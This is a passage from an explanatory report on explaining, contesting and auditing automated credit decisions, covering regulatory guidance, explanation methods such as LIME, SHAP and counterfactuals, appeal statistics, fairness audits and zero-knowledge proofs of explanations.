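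Berry (2026) also reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing claims about practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. A lender that favours northern addresses is a typical target for such a claim. Regulators can find this kind of discrimination by comparing approval rates between groups, without relying on the lender's explanation. If fewer regulators do this, detection depends more on the letters, which would list an address and raise no suspicion.

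In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. The new guidance recommends validating and monitoring models, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes refusal letters.

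The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) approves of dropping a framework that did not fit language models but objects to not replacing it. It warns that banks may set up committees and policies that only appear to address a risk. Less detailed guidance has the advantage of giving banks no checklist to tailor their explanations to, but it also leaves more of the questions up to individual examiners.

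In May, the OCC named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November, it issued a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' ordinary business use of what the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) calls "super intelligence."

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI guidance for banks for not addressing the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every unfavourable credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. American law already entitles refused applicants to reasons, so the guarantee would add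 little unless it required better explanations. Audits would add more, because applicants cannot tell from the reasons they receive, or from the law requiring them, whether those reasons are true.

### How explanation methods measure up

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and comparisons with similar applicants who got a different result. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six people. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the explanation methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

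The sample is small, and State and colleagues designed the study before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. But all the participants worked on law and AI, so if they had trouble understanding the explanations, most refused applicants would probably have more trouble.

Sovrano and colleagues tried to give developers more practical help. They selected ten widely used explanation methods and rated each from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act might require. These are some of the ratings for three of the methods:

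| Method | Includes only factors that mattered | Leaves out only factors that didn't matter | Covers the full reasoning | Stable under small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues began with estimates from ChatGPT, reviewed the literature and changed every estimate. They rated the methods only relative to one another. SHAP's two top marks are for exact values, which programs usually have to approximate. Its 4 for stability may also be too high for some uses, since Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP runs on one credit data set often produced different leading factors.

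The researchers then combine such ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each method and article of the Act. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. Used as they intend, the score can help a developer avoid a poor method. But they also envisage lawyers and engineers setting a minimum for each property, and engineers then choosing or adapting methods to meet it. That would turn the ratings into targets. A bank could choose SHAP for its high score, then pick the comparison group that gives the most convenient reasons, without changing the score.

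### Complying without explaining much

Lists of standard reasons are the easiest way to turn a duty to explain into a routine. They let applicants compare letters and regulators count the reasons, and they make lenders less likely to invent something. But they work poorly when a model uses far more inputs than there are reasons on the list. If a lender assigns 1,000 inputs to two dozen reasons, each reason has to represent more than 40 inputs on average. Suppose one input is how often the applicant shops at discount stores. The lender's software might file it under "income insufficient", which would give an applicant with a good income a false reason, or under "other", which would be true but wouldn't help the applicant.

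Regulation B prohibits the first of these letters. It also prohibits an unexplained "other", because it requires specific reasons. But only people who know which inputs the software assigned to which reason can see the mistake. A regulator that only counts how many letters contain an approved reason will find that all of them do.

European law does not list what an explanation must contain, and it leaves room for statements that would fit any case. State and colleagues quote the guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. In its example, a lender explains that credit scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it tests its methods regularly to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. The lender could send both statements to every applicant without looking at their files. They resemble the empty explanations that made people trust a nutrition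 app about as much as real explanations did.

The same guidance recommends more specific content, such as which categories of data the lender used, why they are relevant and how it built the profile. Including all of this gives applicants information they can use. But general statements take less work, since a compliance officer can approve them once and the lender can reuse them for years. Lenders could easily respond to the Consumer Credit Directive's requirement to explain the "risks" of automated processing with another general statement, perhaps that automated assessments may occasionally contain errors.

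Accurate wording can also be too vague to use. "Length of employment" is an accurate reason for the toy lender's applicant, but it would be equally accurate for someone who had worked in the same job for six years and needed seven. A counterfactual is more informative if it names a change the person can make or dispute. The GDPR's emphasis on contestation ought to exclude vague wording, since people can't dispute a reason without knowing what was wrong. That doesn't establish whether a more precise explanation helps a challenge succeed.

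Human involvement can become a similar formality. The GDPR gives a provider a reason to add a human before the decision, because Article 22, and the right to an explanation that depends on it, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a provider to make a human available afterwards, which the provider may be tempted to do as cheaply as possible. In either case, the cheapest option is a human who approves whatever the model decided.

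European data protection authorities anticipated this, and Rijo quotes their guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". In practice, it is harder to tell a meaningful review from a token one. An employee who handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application. But a low rate of reversals proves little, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a good model most of the time. An authority would learn more by asking whether reviewers can see the full file, and whether they have the power to overrule the model and ever use that power.

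Even a conscientious reviewer may depend on the same explanation as the applicant. If the reviewer's screen shows the score and three reasons, misleading reasons will affect the review as well as the letter to the applicant. The law can require a second opinion, but that opinion is independent only if the reviewer has other information.

### Enforcement and liability

Regulators have imposed large penalties for automated decisions, but rarely because they compared an explanation with the model and found it false. The biggest case of 2026, described in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently excluded some whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch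 data protection authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

The authority objected to missing information and missing human involvement, which are much easier to prove than a false explanation. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that there was no human review. If Uber had had people approve each suspension and had sent every driver a plausible reason, the authority would have had to investigate how thorough the reviews were and whether the reasons were true.

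Two Italian decisions of October 2026 arose after Deutsche Bank refused a loan to an employee of the postal company Poste Italiane, who had applied through Poste's portal. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 because their privacy notices did not name each other as recipients of her data. The authority did not find that the refusal was automated or assess whether the reasons for it were adequate.

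The case does show that applicants may not know who can explain a decision. According to the bank, they received only the final result, through Poste, and never saw the credit analysis. An applicant in that position may ask the company that didn't make the decision, and a truthful explanation held by the other company is then of no use to them.

The Massachusetts case over the student lender Earnest came closer to addressing what an explanation must contain, because the lender's refusal letters allegedly gave inaccurate reasons. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided how to test whether a reason is accurate.

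Defenders of the present rules can reply that providers don't need to be caught often if the penalties are serious enough. A provider in the EU that violates people's rights under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, refused applicants can sue for their losses and legal costs, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Applicants generally don't have to prove that the lender meant to mislead them. Regulation B excuses clerical and technical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them, but it doesn't excuse a poor method of choosing reasons.

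This deterrent varies greatly in strength. Suppose a lender would have to spend 300,000 a year, in dollars or euros, to validate its reasons properly. If its only risk were a class action with punitive damages of $500,000, it would save money by not validating unless its chance of losing such a case in a given year was above 60 per cent. If the only risk were a €20 million fine, that threshold would be 1.5 per cent. The actual difference is smaller because American lenders also face compensation, legal costs and action by regulators, and most European fines are far below the maximum.

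Court orders for internal documents add to the deterrent, because one applicant with a good lawyer could expose a method the lender had used for thousands of others. This is probably the best argument that liability keeps lenders honest about their reasons, and it applies even to lenders whose explanations pass every routine check.

However, liability for false reasons gives lenders an incentive to be vague, because vague reasons are harder to disprove than precise ones. A lender that writes "you needed three more years in your job" can be wrong about the number, but one that writes "length of employment" is safe as long as its model used that input. Stricter penalties for inaccuracy may therefore make letters more truthful but less informative, unless the law also requires them to be specific enough to use.

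## Whether an explanation gives grounds to contest a decision

A specific, truthful letter can still be of little use to an applicant who thinks the lender's decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that contesting a decision requires different information from seeking recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision. Recourse advice has to name something people can change, such as income, while complaints often concern things they can't easily change, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

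The toy lender may truthfully tell the applicant, who scored 48 and needed 60, that 12,000 more in income would have been enough. This suggests working longer hours. But membership of the favoured group would also have been enough, so the applicant already had a valid complaint when the letter arrived. An applicant who follows the advice may do a lot of extra work to get the loan and never learn that they had grounds to complain.

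### What counts as a wrong decision

Calling a refusal wrong requires a standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues use the lender's own. They expect applicants and lenders to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, so it helps to have an argument that the lender is already committed to accepting. A bank's principle is to lend to people who will repay. The framework compares three decisions:

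| Decision | The lender approves if | Can the lender know this? |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | the person would in fact repay | No |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | Only approximately |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | Yes |

Here x is the person's true data, p(x) is the real probability that someone with this data repays, and τ is the lender's threshold for acceptable risk. The lender knows neither x nor p exactly, so it uses the data in its files, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. "Normatively correct" means only that a decision fits the lender's principle, which may be unjust.

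Suppose the lender's threshold is a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and the data on 100 applicants gives each of them an 85 per cent chance. The lender refuses them all. Every refusal is epistemically correct, but about 85 are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid. None of them can easily prove that. Another applicant's data warrants an estimate of 94 per cent, but the model estimates 88, so the lender refuses. That refusal is epistemically incorrect, because the lender has departed from its own rule.

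Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the complaints an applicant might make, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether this person would repay | Overlooked facts that outweigh the rest |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what this person's data warrants | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
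| Somewhere contestability | The lender would decide wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the first two levels give the lender a reason to reverse the decision. The other two are about a person similar to the applicant, and that person may not exist.

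### Why explanations reveal errors about somebody else

People usually argue that explanations give grounds for complaint because they can be compared with common sense. In a standard set of German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom the model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Most people would expect two almost identical applications to get the same answer, and would not expect asking for more money to help.

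If these intuitions are right, the model has made at least one mistake. Either it should have approved this applicant, or it should also refuse an otherwise identical person who asks for 1,382. The counterfactual doesn't show which, so the lender could admit the mistake, correct it by refusing both, and leave the applicant no better off.

The model in this example was less accurate than simply approving everyone, which would have been right in about 70 per cent of test cases, compared with the model's 68 per cent. The researchers also chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. A better model might produce fewer such oddities, but the logical gap would remain.

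An example adapted from theirs shows the gap. Each applicant's score, between 0 and 1, is their real chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve everyone who scores above 0.5. The lender's model estimates that chance as twice the score if the score is below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score otherwise.

| Score (real chance) | Model's estimate | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
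| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The closeness of a counterfactual does not show whether the refusal was the error. The applicant with 0.20 learns that a score of 0.26 would have been enough and rightly complains that so small a difference shouldn't matter, but the lender's error is approving people with 0.26. The applicant with 0.80 would also have got the loan with a score 0.06 away, but here the error is the refusal.

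LIME is no better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones. It gives the same weight, −2, for the applicants with scores of 0.60 and 0.80, meaning that a higher score lowers the model's estimate. Since a higher score in fact means a better chance of repaying, the model must be inaccurate near both scores, yet it rightly approves the first applicant and wrongly refuses the second. Even the conclusion that the model is inaccurate depends on LIME fitting the model closely, because a loose fit can give a weight the wrong sign.

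Freiesleben and colleagues make the same argument about anchors, though less tidily. An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar cases, such as "refuse if the loan runs for more than 31 months and the applicant has this type of bank account". An applicant might object that good savings are reason enough to approve such a loan. If good savings are enough and the applicant has them, the refusal is wrong, but that follows without the anchor. If the applicant doesn't have them, the conflict between the anchor and the objection shows only that the model misjudges other people.

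All of this assumes that the intuitions are correct, and often they aren't. For example, heavy debts can outweigh a very high income that seems sufficient for a loan.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal, and wrong data is the simplest. Suppose the toy lender's file lists our applicant as having two years in the job instead of five. With the correct figure, the score is 40 + 20 = 60, and the lender approves. It could uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. Real files may contain errors such as an outdated job, a duplicated debt or a court judgment against someone with the same name.

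Applicants can tell whether a lender's file on them is accurate, but they need to see it first, and the lender needs them to point out errors. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used and letting them try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. A lender could still withhold inputs that it had calculated from the file, or demand proof that few people can supply. But this evidence is the hardest of the three to game, because an outsider can compare a payslip with the lender's record.

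The second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many choices that hardly affect accuracy, such as the random seed, and other choices would have produced a different model. Suppose that a lender trains 100 models in this way, and that 35 approve an applicant and 65 refuse. If approval is right, a model picked at random had a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. If refusal is right, it had a 35 per cent chance. The chance of a wrong decision was therefore at least

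min(share approving, share refusing) = 35 per cent

This figure can never exceed 50 per cent, so it can't show that a refusal was probably wrong. It can also understate the strength of a complaint. If 95 models approve and the lender used one of the five that refuse, the figure falls to 5 per cent, although the applicant's case is much stronger than before. Applicants should therefore receive both shares. The calculation also assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

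Applicants can't produce this evidence themselves. A provider could easily weaken it by training 100 near-copies of its model, which would almost always agree. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random from all the plausible, accurate ones, without regard to the applicant's data, but the provider would still decide which models are plausible.

The third kind is overlooked facts. If a program accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the program never considered. Our applicant might have spent ten years in the same profession before changing employers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional facts cannot increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the lender predicts as well as possible both with and without them.

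That result assumes that the lender has the additional facts about everyone. In a dispute, applicants choose what to send and leave out whatever would hurt them. The lender also rarely has data on how much such facts matter, so the applicant has to argue how much they should count. Because the applicant holds this evidence, the provider can't hide it, but can still ignore it. If a regulator counted how many replies acknowledged the new evidence, a provider could get a perfect score by adding a standard sentence such as "we have considered your additional information" to every reply.

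Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want correct decisions, as when a creditworthy applicant tries to convince a bank that wants creditworthy customers. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions mainly when the data was wrong. People have the right to correct errors in their data, but a provider may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, who doesn't know which of them affected the decision. An applicant who is told that the reason was low income knows to check the income entry, without anyone having to explain the model's internal workings.

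This works if the letter happens to name the incorrect entry. If the letter names income but the file is wrong about years in the job, the applicant would check the income, find it correct and perhaps give up. Huang and Grote make the same objection with an imagined mortgage applicant whose recorded debts are out of date. They recommend asking applicants to confirm their records, which would reveal the error whatever the explanation.

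Counterfactuals look more useful if the aim is a review rather than a reversal. Huang and Grote require a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and set a higher standard for overturning a decision. The applicant who would have been approved for a larger loan could reasonably demand a review, even though this oddity doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two 2026 papers comes from this difference in standards.

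A counterfactual can also show someone which overlooked fact to raise. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the risk would be low if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned that vegans tend to get too little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case creates a risk of too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. Without the explanation, he would have had no reason to mention the disorder. But he also needs to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and many patients wouldn't know that.

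What a person has to show also depends on how the provider handles complaints. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- A person decides afresh and ignores the model.
- A person decides with the model's output and the complaint in view.
- A person checks the data and the processing, and the model decides again.
- The model decides again with nobody involved.

If a human reconsiders the application, proving that the model was wrong has little practical effect, because the applicant has to persuade that person that they will repay. If the lender only reruns the model, new arguments have no effect unless they change an input.

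Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are harder to provide, and harder to use for complaints, than they first appear. They propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The toy lender's applicant could then find out what would have happened to a member of the other group, instead of relying on the counterfactual the lender chose to print. The lender would have to keep a copy of the model it used at the time and run the queries on that copy.

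The number of questions must be limited because outsiders could otherwise reconstruct the model or infer private data about other people. But a small number may not be enough. A model might still refuse an applicant if only her race or only her gender were changed, and approve her only if she were a white man. Testing every combination of three such changes takes seven questions, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,023. A case worker who has seen similar complaints could suggest which combinations to test first, but Huang and Grote do not estimate what this would cost.

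### Complaints about discrimination

The toy lender's applicant may have no case under the framework of Freiesleben and colleagues. The data on file is correct, and if members of the favoured group really do repay more often, the refusal may be what the lender's own standard requires. The applicant would then have to challenge the standard itself on ethical grounds, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections to others.

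A customer of the Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi successfully contested a decision to refuse him credit. In July 2015 he had applied for credit to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, Svea first told him that the decision needed no justification, then that it had relied on an outside company's score. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The customer had no record of missed payments, and Svea had not asked about his income. The score depended on factors such as his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

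In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea did not appeal. The ombudsman, quoted by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.

Either counterfactual would have given him strong grounds for a complaint, but they emerged only because he had already complained. He also did not need to show that the score was inaccurate. Men in Finland did default more often than women, but the tribunal objected to judging him by that fact. FIN-FSA (2020), the country's financial supervisor, later reminded all banks that their scoring must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, against an individual customer or a whole group.

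Indirect discrimination is harder to show from a single case. Suppose the toy lender awards its 12 points for a northern address, and 90 per cent of the favoured group and 10 per cent of the other live in the north. Our applicant could learn that a northern address would have been enough, which sounds like a preference about geography. If address and finances are otherwise unrelated, the lender approves 90 per cent of the favoured group and 10 per cent of the other among people with 48 to 59 points for income and job. Those approval rates are the evidence of discrimination, and no explanation of one decision contains them. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

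Group figures can't replace individual explanations either. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well across groups and still reject a particular applicant because of race. An applicant may therefore need both, but only the provider or an authority is likely to have the group figures.

### How often people appeal and how often they succeed

The best figures on appeals come from health insurance and social media rather than lending, and they mix automated decisions with human ones. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the patients* cites an analysis of American plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces in 2023, in which patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of 73 million denials. Some people don't know they can appeal, and others receive no detailed instructions.

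People who appeal often win. The AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren’t there more?* reports that 83.2 per cent of appeals against insurers' refusals to authorise treatment in advance succeeded at least in part in 2022. A study reported by Healthcare Dive found that the share of denials overturned on appeal in New York rose from 38 per cent in 2019 to almost 53 per cent in 2025. Human error and outdated medical criteria are possible causes, so the rise doesn't show that automation made decisions worse.

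The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

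Appeals can have a high success rate even when most decisions are right, since people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. The rate can also be high when most errors go uncorrected. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100,000 of a million claims. If 10,000 patients appeal and 8,000 of them win, the success rate is 80 per cent, but 92,000 wrong denials stand.

It is much less clear whether better explanations would change these rates. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* describes work by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who argue that many wrongful denials stand partly because confusing letters discourage appeals. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many more people would appeal after a clear letter. The European figures can't establish this either, because the same law gave users new ways to appeal and required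 platforms to state specific reasons.

Appeals may fall because clear letters persuade people that a refusal was right. They may also fall because people who would have won don't appeal, as in the earlier example of the letter with more charts. A regulator that rewarded providers for having few appeals would reward both kinds of letter, as well as providers that made their complaint forms hard to find.

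Providers usually design the first stage of an appeal. In November 2026 the European Commission gave Meta four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to challenge decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva fears that insurers could in future use AI to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal and deny their claims, though she does not claim that insurers have done this.

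Even an independent reviewer may depend on the provider for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, as Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. But according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms often fail to hand over the disputed content. The centre then decides for the user by default, without seeing the post. A similar rule for lending would let a complaint succeed whenever the lender withheld the applicant's file or its model. This would give lenders a reason to produce the evidence, but a default decision would not show whether the original refusal was right.

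## What an auditor can verify

An auditor who does obtain a lender's evidence has three separate questions to answer, and each requires different access.

| Question | Access needed | A result that would expose a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation consistent with the decision? | Explanations, decisions and the applicants' data | The letter says 54 points for income and job are enough, but the lender refused someone with 56 |
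| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | Permission to query the model, and ideally the model and its data | Changing only the group changes the decision, but the explanation doesn't mention the group |
| Is the audited model the one in use? | Records of real decisions | The audited model approves an application that the lender refused |

An auditor needs to check separately whether an explanation matches the model's decisions, whether it identifies the inputs the model used, and whether the lender actually uses that model. An explanation can match every decision and still identify the wrong inputs, and a faithful explanation of the audited model doesn't show how the lender makes decisions if the lender uses a different one.

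An auditor who sees only explanations can find contradictions but little else. An auditor who can also query the model can see how it treats cases the auditor chooses. With the code and training data as well, the auditor can check whether the provider ran its explanation method properly, or retrain the model with different settings. But even then, the auditor can't single out one correct explanation where several are reasonable.

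### Testing decisions instead of explanations

An auditor has to query the model even for the most basic test of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model no longer needs the provider's explanations. Because the provider has no interest in highlighting discrimination, they say, the auditor should ignore its explanations and test the decisions, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on an independent data set. They accept that some of these tests will resemble explanation methods, but it matters to them that the auditor designs and runs the tests.

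Suppose the toy lender files its surrogate, which uses only income and time in the job, as the explanation of its model. The auditor submits our applicant's details twice, changing only the group, and gets one refusal and one approval. This shows that the model's decision depends on the group, which the surrogate leaves out despite its 92 per cent fidelity.

The auditor might not choose such a revealing case. If the group can affect the decision for only 16 per cent of applicants, an auditor who tested ten randomly chosen pairs would miss the preference about 17 per cent of the time, and would need 18 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the lender also disclosed scores, one pair would be enough, because the two scores would always differ by 12.

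The case for ignoring explanations is strongest when the auditor is looking for discrimination. It is weaker when the law entitles applicants to accurate reasons. A lender can treat every group equally and still send letters that give the wrong reasons, so someone has to test the letters too. Explanations can also suggest what to test. A model with a thousand inputs has almost half a million pairs of inputs that might matter in combination, too many for an auditor to try. LIME exposed the classifier that relied on message headers, which few people would have thought to check. An auditor can use LIME the same way, without relying on the provider's explanations.

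### When other inputs stand in for the group

Paired tests work less well if the lender awards its 12 points for a northern address instead of group membership. Changing only the group then has no effect, so the lender passes. Changing the address would reveal the preference, but the auditor has to think of trying it. If the model instead gives 0.3 points for each of forty inputs that are more common in the favoured group, changing any one of them will rarely reverse a decision.

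A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, requires the decision to stay the same when the auditor changes the applicant's group and everything else that belonging to the other group would have changed. Suppose that employers' past discrimination has left members of the favoured group earning 5,000 more. A lender that considers only income and job will pass a test that changes only the applicant's group, but it may fail when the auditor also adds 5,000 to the favoured applicant's income.

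Data alone can't settle which auditor is right. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that post-hoc explanation methods can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions. An auditor who tests decisions directly doesn't have to rely on the provider's explanations, but still needs causal assumptions.

Approval rates by group are useful because the auditor doesn't need to know which inputs stand in for group membership. A large gap would appear whether the lender used addresses or forty harmless-looking inputs. The gap could also reflect real differences in people's finances, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

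### How much an audit can miss

When an auditor has only a surrogate, it helps to know how much fairer the surrogate could look than the model. To measure this, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, proposed setting a minimum fidelity and calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach it. A fair-looking surrogate is good evidence of a fair model if that range is narrow and close to the model's own unfairness, but weak evidence if the range is wide.

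They tried this with neural networks trained on American census data and on criminal records from Florida. The range was wider for the census data, so a reassuring surrogate would be weaker evidence there. They also found that misleading surrogates often matched the model about as well on people outside the original sample, so checking fidelity on a second group of people would not reliably expose a misleading surrogate.

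A surrogate's error rate limits how far the gap it shows between two groups' approval rates can be from the real gap. If the groups are the same size, each percentage point of error can change the gap by at most two percentage points, because one per cent of all applicants is two per cent of either group. The toy lender's surrogate has an error of 8 per cent and treats the groups equally. If the groups' finances are alike, it shows no gap, but the real gap could be as large as 16 percentage points. The gap is that large if 16 per cent of each group have between 48 and 60 points for income and job, since the lender approves all of these people in one group and none in the other.

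A surrogate with 98 per cent fidelity could hide a gap of at most 4 points, so raising the fidelity threshold provides some protection. This is compatible with Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Such an explanation may name the wrong inputs, but it reproduces the model's approval rates exactly, so an auditor who compares those rates will still see the gap.

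An audit can also become misleading if the company later changes its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much fairness an audit of limited size can guarantee. In their analysis, the auditor sees the decisions on at most B people from a fixed list. The company may then use any model that gives those people the same results, however complicated the model is. N is the number of refusals in the favoured group plus the number of approvals in the other group, since reversing any of these decisions would widen the gap. Whichever people the auditor picks, the gap in approval rates could grow by at least

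(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero. When the groups are equal in size, the formula gives exactly the growth that the best possible choice of people would leave open.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the audited model approves 300 from the favoured group and 250 from the other, a gap of 10 points. N is the 200 rejected applicants in the favoured group plus the 250 approved applicants in the other, or 450. An auditor who checks 100 people can't rule out the gap growing by (450 − 100)/500, or 70 points. To rule out any growth, the auditor would have to check all 450.

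The guarantee is weaker still if the audited sample must also give a reasonable estimate of the model's gap, because the auditor can't concentrate on the most useful cases. With equal numbers from each group and an allowed error of five points, the same 100 checks would still allow the gap to grow by at least 78.5 points.

These figures describe what an audit can guarantee in the worst case and don't measure how companies behave. A real lender would struggle to hide a gap of 80 points from anyone who saw its approval rates. Verma and colleagues also ran experiments on data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants. When the company could choose only among ordinary types of model, the gap could grow less than the theorem allows. Checking more people reduced the possible growth but did not eliminate it, and checking people near the boundary between approval and refusal reduced it more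 than checking people at random.

The result also holds only if the auditor cannot see what happens after the audit. An auditor who could confirm that the model had not changed would not face this problem.

### Confirming that the model is still the same

The auditor's simplest check is to collect decisions directly from applicants, submit the same applications to the audited model and compare the results. If the lender's real model gives a different decision in 5 per cent of cases, a random sample of 59 applications has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch.

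This doesn't require new technology, but applicants must agree to share their files, and the auditor needs every input the model used. The auditor has to get the decisions from applicants because the lender could choose which ones to hand over. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a routine update or a corrected record, so the lender should get a chance to explain it.

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for a lender to dispute which model the auditor examined. The lender publishes a short code calculated from its model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but in practice the lender can't find a different model that matches it. If a court later orders the lender to produce the model, an expert can check whether it matches the code. The lender has to publish a new code whenever it retrains the model, and the old audit doesn't cover the new version. A commitment by itself doesn't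 prove that a particular decision came from that model.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, add that proof. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The procedure works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model. It also publishes or commits to the settings of its explanation method, which is a version of LIME.
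2. An applicant submits their data and a random number. The bank combines this number with one it chose earlier to determine which altered copies of the application LIME will use, so neither side controls the sample.
3. The bank sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks that the committed model and the stated method really produced the explanation.

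Such a proof would make it much easier to enforce rules that require providers to declare their explanation method beforehand. The bank couldn't rerun LIME until it got a convenient result, or use one model for decisions and another for explanations. Applicants wouldn't have to collect other people's letters to look for inconsistencies, which Yadav and colleagues consider impractical for individual customers.

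In tests, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, a bank with 1,000 refusals would need up to about 25 hours on one server, which seems feasible. But the models tested were tiny, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or combinations of five or six decision trees. Adapting the neural networks to the proof software also reduced their accuracy by about 1 per cent. A bank with a much larger model would need to time its own proofs.

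Yadav and colleagues also adapted LIME for applicants who are far from being approved. The model may also refuse every altered copy of such an application, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. Their version searches for a nearby case that the model approves and explains the model's behaviour there. Each proof took almost five minutes, compared with just over one minute for standard LIME in the same configuration.

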